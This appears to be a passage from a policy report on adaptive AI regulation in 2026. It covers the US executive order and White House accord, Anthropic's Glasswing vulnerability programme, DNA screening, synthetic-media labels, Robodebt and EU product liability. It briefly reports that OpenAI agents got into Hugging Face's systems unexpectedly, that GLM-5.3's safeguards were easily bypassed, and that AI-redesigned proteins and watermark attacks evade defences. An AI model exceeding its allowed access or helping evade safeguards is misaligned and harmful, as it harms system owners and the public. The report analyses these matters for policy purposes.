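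The 30-day limit came out of political bargaining. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. There is no public evidence that 30 days is the right length. A thorough test that took 45 days would have fit within the draft's limit but not the signed order's.

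The order set short deadlines for government agencies, which had to design the voluntary framework by 1 August (Latham & Watkins, 2026). By mid-October the administration still had not published it. The order sets no date for reviewing whether the tests work or whether 30 days is enough, so any revision depends on officials deciding to review these questions.

Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two Anthropic models, which led to their suspension. The US government can evidently change its approach very fast. But other developers can't work out what they must do from a sudden licensing requirement, and adaptive regulation is supposed to let them see changes coming.

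### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

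The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
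| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the technical controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face's systems this way in July, so this pledge does seem to respond to a known harm.

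The parties took about nine weeks to add these dates, whereas the EU took about eight months to move its own. Voluntary commitments can change quickly because they don't require legislation, but companies can also abandon them quickly. These commitments bind only the six signatories, which don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed. They will show whether the companies have hired auditors, but not much about what the auditors find. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor had examined very little. The published commitments also don't require the companies to release the results or act on them.

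The auditors' independence is another concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but the question is a good one because an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may lose its client by reporting bad news. In the programmes that McCray and colleagues studied, the bodies that judged the evidence were much more independent of the people whose decisions the evidence affected.

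If the six companies in the Accord try different controls and share what works, officials can still draw on that experience when they write a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. For the Accord to be adaptive regulation, the government would need to set a date for that decision and have access to the audit results before then.

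### Certainty, lobbying and staff

Companies find it harder to invest in compliance if the rules may soon change. Suppose a testing laboratory costs €10 million and cuts a company's cost of complying with a rule by €3 million a year. If officials review the rule every two years and have a 50% chance of scrapping it each time, the rule lasts four years on average and the laboratory saves €12 million. If they review it every year with the same chance, the rule lasts two years on average and the laboratory saves only €6 million, so the company is better off not building it.

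Regulators similarly struggle to enforce a rule that everyone expects them to soften, and companies that comply early may feel cheated. A company that had prepared for the EU's August 2026 deadline spent money that its slower competitors could avoid spending for another 16 months. Those competitors may reasonably expect a further delay in 2027.

Lawmakers can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the goal and the review dates while leaving the details open. A hospital supplier could then plan on having to prove its tool is accurate, even if the required test changes. Rules should probably be most adaptable where evidence is changing fastest. McCray and colleagues similarly suggest using planned adaptation selectively, where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes are very high.

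Each review is also an opportunity for lobbying. A rule with an 80% chance of surviving any one review has only a 33% chance of surviving five. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups dislike repeated reviews because companies can better afford to contest the same rule repeatedly. They also suspect that many companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one. This may explain why reviews have so few committed supporters.

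Lobbying can also correct mistakes, because companies know what a rule costs them. The EPA has relaxed some air standards after reviews and tightened others. Publishing an independent summary of the evidence before negotiations start would help people tell a justified change from a favour to industry. For example, before Trump cut the access period from 90 days to 30, officials could have published an estimate of how long useful hacking tests take.

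All of this requires staff. US officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone re-examining old ones. The 36 evaluation staff at the EU's AI Office have to test models and investigate incidents while the Commission reviews its lists of risky uses every year. If two urgent investigations each occupy ten of them, 16 are left for everything else. *Radical Optionality* argues for building governments' capacity now because it is useful whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

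AI developers could contribute to a fund for studies of widely used models. The US Institute of Medicine proposed a similar arrangement for drugs in 2006, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects. Regulators would review every new drug after five years on the market, and a public-private partnership would find money for the necessary studies. The US National Academies, which run the nutrition reviews, already prevent sponsors from choosing the experts or approving the report before its release, and the same safeguard would suit an AI fund.

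## Can defences be built in time?

New rules can fix a flaw in a hospital's software or stop a suspicious DNA order only if someone has built the defence. Workable defences existed early in software, biology and synthetic media, but many were not fully in place when the capabilities they guard against became widely available.

### Software flaws and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash servers remotely. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security, and that 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unfixed.

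Anthropic (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The aim was to use the adaptation buffer to repair widely used software.

To protect a hospital, someone has to find the flaw in its software, the maintainers have to write a fix, and the hospital has to install it. Mythos Preview mainly sped up the first step.

Even that gain is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

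The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also jumped, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in searching are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

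### How many flaws have been fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders cannot count how many have been fixed because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch what they find without announcing it. Mozilla, however, reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148.

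Anthropic also scanned open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and publishes a running count of reports and fixes. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith (2026)), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic (2026)).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
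| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes users installed | No count | No count |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

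Progress is limited by how fast people can review possible flaws and fix the real ones. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code are faster. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using a security tool built on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

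Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is unimpressed by the programme. The company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and reports that attackers have exploited only two of them. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them first. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, fewer than the dashboard shows, because it uses a separate ledger that Anthropic publishes. Even by the dashboard's figure, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported.

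The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real. But curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service, confirmed six as minor, and were still deciding on nine. The figures are not directly comparable because the firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers see no need to fix it, and OSS Scanner sends out findings that no human has reviewed.

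### Getting users to install the fix

In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used the flaw to spread around the world through computers without the fix, and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. A fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same faulty program, and each month half of those still exposed install the fix. After three months, 125 are still exposed. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, so it would count this one as patched from the first day.

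Security researchers usually give maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw won't stay secret for months. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which fits this explanation, although some of the rise may reflect a backlog of record-keeping.

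The new deadline puts more pressure on maintainers who are already overloaded. Anthropic will include a suggested fix with its reports where it can, and will agree on longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software.

### When open models caught up

Glasswing's partners had less than five months before an open-weight model achieved results similar to Mythos Preview's on one important test. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues got round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

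GLM-5.3 was still behind the newest closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. A US government assessment put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

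Open-source defences were not ready. Two months after the weights came out, maintainers still had not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. But no visible wave of attacks had followed. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This is mildly reassuring, though victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and serious attacks take time to plan.

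Lawfare explains that open models help skilled attackers work faster but can't run a whole campaign on request. It also describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so attackers didn't have to wait for open ones.

### Who gets early access

Critics object that selective early access favours large companies and allied states. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies, and all 11 outside partners that Anthropic named at launch are based in the United States. The British government's AISI was able to test the model, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its promised access on the day of the June suspension.

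It made sense for Glasswing to start with large companies because their fixes also protect people outside the programme. When Microsoft fixes Windows, for example, a clinic in Peru that uses it is safer too. But partners also benefit directly. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and smaller banks outside the programme had no such help.

Anthropic has since given more defenders access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October it merged Glasswing with another programme to create three tiers of access. Wider access is fairer but makes a leak more likely. If each partner has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker reach the model, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 partners and 63% with 1,000.

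A developer can avoid some of this conflict by sharing the vulnerabilities its model finds without sharing the model itself. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes one such service, OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects that sign up free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. A government could pay for the same service for hospitals and water companies, including those in poorer countries.

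### DNA screening

Most laboratories that need synthetic DNA order it from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse or report suspicious requests. This defence works the same way whether the customer got help from an open model, a hosted model or a textbook.

Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to common screening rules, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Screening could still stop fewer than 80% of malicious buyers, because they can look for a company that doesn't screen. Companies that do screen can also miss suspicious orders. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders that should have raised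 concern, 36 of 38 suppliers filled them.

AI can make DNA orders harder to screen by redesigning a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles anything in the screening database. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that screening software missed many such designs. The team told the software's developers before publishing, and most of them updated their tools. The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Since only a few companies make this software, one round of updates could improve screening at many DNA suppliers.

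The laws on screening are weaker than the screening technology. In 2024, the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but this did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace these rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill from early 2026 would require all US suppliers to screen. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory across the EU.

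When several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because their models might help novices make biological weapons, neither the United States nor Britain required every DNA supplier to screen orders. Compulsory screening would be fairer to careful suppliers, who now pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines, so the rules would also have to cover the makers of those machines.

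### Disease surveillance

If screening fails, doctors and laboratories need to spot an outbreak early. They can look for unusual illness in hospitals, and test travellers and sewage for viruses. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means responding when an eighth as many people are infected.

The US wastewater programme, which began in 2020, covers communities with well over 100 million people. Like most such programmes, it mainly tests for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could also reveal an unfamiliar virus, but this costs much more and few places do it routinely.

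Early detection gives governments more time to respond, but vaccines still take months to develop. Governments first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even in 100 days, infections that doubled weekly would grow more than 10,000-fold, so masks, clean air and isolation would have to slow the spread until a vaccine was ready.

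### Labels and detectors for synthetic media

The three main defences against fake images, audio and video are labels that show where a file came from, tools that detect fakes, and laws against harmful uses. All three were far from ready when image generators became popular in 2022.

Provenance labels record how someone made or edited a file. The best-known type, Content Credentials, is a digitally signed record attached to the file, and an AI company can use it to mark an image as AI-generated. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and platforms can strip it during upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. In a larger test that year, the publication Indicator found that platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

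A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is harder to lose because it is part of the image or sound itself. But Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) presents an attack that cut the detection rate of even the most resistant watermark tested to 43%. Users of an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real.

Detectors can examine files that carry no mark, but they do much worse on fakes that circulate online than on the older collections researchers use to test them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that people had shared online in 2024, and found that they scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure than they had on the older collections. People also struggle to spot fakes. A 2024 review of 56 studies found that they were correct about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

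Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of the videos on a platform are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both fake and real videos. Of every 10,000 videos, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes but also 495 real ones, so 84% of its warnings are wrong. A platform can use those warnings to choose which videos people should check, but would be unwise to delete flagged videos automatically.

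Lawmakers have started to require labels. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content began in August 2026, with extra time for products already on the market. California requires large AI companies to offer a free tool for detecting content their systems generate, and from 2027 large platforms there must preserve provenance records. The platform rule is important because most labels are lost when content is posted to platforms.

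### Laws on intimate images

A label does little for the victim of a fake sexual image, who is harmed even if everybody knows the image is fake. Removing the image quickly helps more. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan tested how well platforms do this voluntarily. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported 25 as breaches of copyright, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own policy on intimate images, and X removed none in three weeks. The test was small and covered one platform, but it suggests that platforms act much faster when the law requires them to.

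The US Take It Down Act imposes such a duty. Its criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed it in May 2025, but platforms had a year to set up a system for removing images within 48 hours. They must also try to remove identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise them if they don't comply. The first conviction under the Act came in April 2026, when a man in Ohio pleaded guilty.

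During that extra year, around New Year 2026, users of X got its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature after regulators in several countries intervened. Victims in the United States still had no legal right to have the images removed within 48 hours, because that part of the Act did not apply until May.

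It is hard to know how well platforms comply, because the Act doesn't require them to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond. Regulators could find out by repeating the Michigan test every few months.

Britain has also made it a crime to create these images, and the EU's AI Omnibus banned AI systems built to make them. Authorities can use these laws to shut down a website, but they will rarely catch someone who uses an open-weight model at home.

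### Why some defences arrive sooner

Defences arrive sooner when few people have to act. Mozilla can fix Firefox and update most copies automatically, whereas a fix for a hospital's software may need action by thousands of separate IT departments. A few dozen DNA suppliers could protect everyone if all of them screened their orders. Harmful businesses can also depend on a few companies. In 2025, Indicator examined 85 websites that sell fake nude images and found that 62 of them used services from Amazon or Cloudflare.

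Defence also depends on how much money and time each side has to spend. An automated check on a DNA order costs little compared with what an attacker must spend on equipment and skilled work. Fake images favour the attacker, because making one takes seconds and getting it removed can take the victim hours. Platforms can change this by storing a digital fingerprint of each reported image and using it to block further copies, so that victims don't have to report each one. In software, AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check most of the fixes. Defenders could regain the advantage if AI becomes as good at writing reliable fixes as it is at finding flaws, at least for code whose owners can install the fixes quickly.

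Governments also have to fund defences before the threat arrives. In 2020, the US government paid companies to start making COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, which saved months. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the national programme that monitors wastewater for disease from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

Glasswing began with much more money for finding flaws than for fixing them. Alongside the $100 million in credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift support towards fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed. If each of the 4,458 unfixed flaws took 20 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, fixing them all would cost about $9 million. A government or a large AI company could afford that, but few people know each program well enough to do the work,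 and training more takes time.

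## Which harms can be undone?

When a defence arrives too late, the harm may still be reversible, but "reversal" can mean four things. Suppose faulty software cuts off a woman's disability benefit. The government can stop the cause by switching the software off, which protects other claimants. It can repair the damage by paying her the money she missed, and it can compensate her for months of worry. Restoring the situation she was in before the mistake may be impossible if she has lost her home.

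| Harm | Stop the cause | Repair the damage | Compensate the victim | Restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful automated decision | Usually possible | Reverse the decision and pay the arrears | Interest and damages | Possible if the correction comes quickly |
| Circulated fake image | Platforms can block copies, but private ones remain | Removal and public corrections limit the damage | Damages, if the victim can find someone to sue | No, because people can't unsee it |
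| Lost occupation | Hard, because employers gain from automation | Retraining or a different job | Income support | Rarely |
| Loss of life | Prevents further deaths | Impossible | Payments to the family | Impossible |

Whether a harm can be undone doesn't depend on whether the model can be withdrawn. A provider can switch off a hosted diagnostic tool overnight, but this won't help a patient who has already died from a misdiagnosis. Banks can refund fraud victims even when the gang used an open-weight model that nobody can recall. The case for restricting a capability in advance is strongest when the model can't be withdrawn and the harm can't be undone, as with an open-weight model that helps someone start a pandemic.

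### Robodebt

Australia's attempt to repair the harm from Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme, is well documented. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. According to ACS's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the system divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, it automatically raised a debt.

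This method fails for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would spread his earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, discussed it as a case of automated decision-making and data matching. An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

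| Step | Date | Years after the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Government stops raising debts from averaged income alone | November 2019 | 4 |
| Most refunds paid | Late 2020 | 5 |
| First settlement paid | September 2022 | 7 |
| Court approves a second settlement | June 2026 | 11 |
| Fixed payments due | October 2026 to March 2027 | 11 to 12 |
| Individually assessed payments due to start | Mid-2028 | 13 |

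The government was slow even to stop the scheme causing the harm. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it continued for almost three more years.

The first settlement was worth A$112 million. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action* explains that people received roughly the interest they could have earned on the money they had repaid. The victims reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government has also promised to exempt the payments from tax and income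 tests so that they don't reduce anyone's benefits. The later dates in the table come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, far more than the debts it had wrongly claimed. Some victims went without food, and some died by suicide.

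This case was easy to repair in several ways. The government was solvent, it knew whom it had charged, and it could identify the wrong debts because they all came from the same rule. If a machine-learning model had scored each claim using hundreds of variables, officials might have had to review the decisions one by one. At half an hour each, 433,000 reviews would take about 120 full-time staff one year. Agencies could make automated decisions easier to correct by recording the data and software version behind each one.

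### Why structural harms last

Robodebt's victims could at least point to a wrong decision. Structural harms are harder to reverse because of what Collingridge called entrenchment.

Suppose a country's hospitals let AI read all their scans and stop training radiologists. If 4% of its 5,000 radiologists retire each year, about 2,700 will be left after 15 years. Many of those may be out of practice, though the evidence on skill loss is mixed. Reversing the decision would then take years, because new specialists would have to be trained and some of the people who could have taught them will have retired. Hospitals will also have bought equipment, signed contracts and redesigned their departments around the software.

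These investments can make it rational to keep a bad arrangement. Suppose the software saves hospitals $10 million a year but does $12 million of harm to patients, for a net loss of $2 million a year. If switching back costs $50 million, the country would need 25 years to recover the cost. Economic models of adoption treat this irreversibility as a fixed probability, but in practice it probably grows with each contract and retirement.

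Those who gain from the arrangement also have reason to defend it. If it ended, the software company would lose its sales, and the hospitals would have to find $10 million a year for staff. The harmed patients may not even know that the software was at fault. Some defenders will have a good case, since patients who now get their results in an hour would have to wait longer.

Discrimination can become entrenched through data. If hiring software wrongly rejects young applicants from one district, they get less work experience, and the next system may reject them for lacking it. Janjeva and colleagues warn that AI bias could deepen existing inequalities until they become intractable. Correcting the software at that point would remove the original error, but it would not give the applicants the years of experience they missed.

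### Two slow phase-outs

Societies have sometimes removed entrenched technologies. The American engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in developing two of them at General Motors: leaded petrol in 1921 and chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants in 1928.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996. Developing countries did so by 2010, with help from a fund financed by rich countries. The world has now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

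The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Even a full recovery won't undo the skin cancers that the extra radiation caused.

Leaded petrol took longer to remove. It went on sale in 1923, and workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. US officials investigated and allowed sales to continue. The United States began cutting the lead content in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

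Lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. But the damage lead had done to children's brains was permanent. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

CFCs were easier to phase out than leaded petrol, partly because a few chemical companies made most of them and could sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Leaded petrol involved refineries and drivers all over the world, and some older engines relied on the lead to protect their valves.

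The comparison fails in several ways for a model that anyone can copy. Closing factories limits the supply of CFCs because every kilogram has to be manufactured, whereas a single saved copy of a model is enough to make a million more. CFCs also eventually break down, while a file can last indefinitely. Finally, air measurements can reveal violations of the treaty. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Measuring stations can't detect someone running a model on a private computer.

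A safer replacement also may not end demand for an old AI model. A household with a new refrigerator has no reason to want the old chemical back, but a criminal may prefer an old model because it lacks the new one's safeguards. The phase-outs are a better guide to reversing mass adoption. If 95% of employers drop a biased hiring tool, most of the harm stops, even if copies of the tool survive.

### What changes for software in the EU

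Liability law makes the person or company responsible for a harm pay for it. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software much more clearly than the 1985 law it replaces. Victims have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Products put on the market before that date stay under the old law.

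The directive treats AI systems as products, whether they run on a user's device or a provider's server. But it does not count information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a defect in the software or just bad information.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software after they sell it, as long as they can still update it. Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses is safe when a patient buys it, but an update two years later makes it recommend too much. The company can't escape liability by showing that the original version was safe. It can also be liable if it fails to supply a necessary security update and someone is hurt as a result. If the company supplies the update but the patient negligently fails to install it, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

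The European Union's directive exempts non-commercial suppliers of open-source software, but not companies that build that software into commercial products. Under the directive's recitals, posting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial supply. Charging for it does, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data serve only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its cloud service is supplying them commercially. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model, so those models may not meet the directive's description of free and open-source software. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability.

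The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless people use it only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a breach. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. A rejected job applicant or the victim of a scheme like Robodebt would therefore have to claim under another law. So would many victims of fake sexual images, unless they could show both psychological injury and a defect in the software.

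EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law for a while, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does.

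A separate proposal from 2022 would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm, including discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Part of the dispute concerns harm during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Product Liability Directive does little to cover such harm, because a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

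### When victims can't prove their case or collect

The directive makes it easier to prove that AI caused an injury. A court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

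Even this easier standard is too high for some harms that appear only in statistics. In the earlier example, AI raised the number of injuries from 100 to 130, so the chance that it caused any particular one was 23%, which a court would hardly call likely. The court could instead award every victim 23% of their losses. The company would then pay the equivalent of 30 injuries, the number it caused, but the 30 people it injured would get less than a quarter of what they lost, and 100 others would receive money for injuries it did not cause.

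Companies also have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. AI developers are likely to rely on this when a model behaves in a way nobody expected. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, so courts will have to reconcile the two.

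Slow harms may come to light too late for a claim. Victims normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They also lose the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. Many people who breathed leaded exhaust as children would have missed even the 25-year deadline by the time researchers could estimate the damage.

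A victim who wins a lawsuit may still get nothing if the company can't pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets that causes $500 million of damage can pay at most 0.4% of it. The threat of a lawsuit also gives such a company too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or authorised representative there, but a model downloaded from an anonymous account may have neither. In both situations, the EU's Product Liability Directive lets governments use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

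### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would help victims when the company responsible is insolvent. Since the 1930s, Britain has required drivers to insure against injuring others, so a victim's compensation doesn't depend on the driver's savings. A government could similarly bar companies from selling high-risk AI systems without enough cover. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect systems and charge careless companies more.

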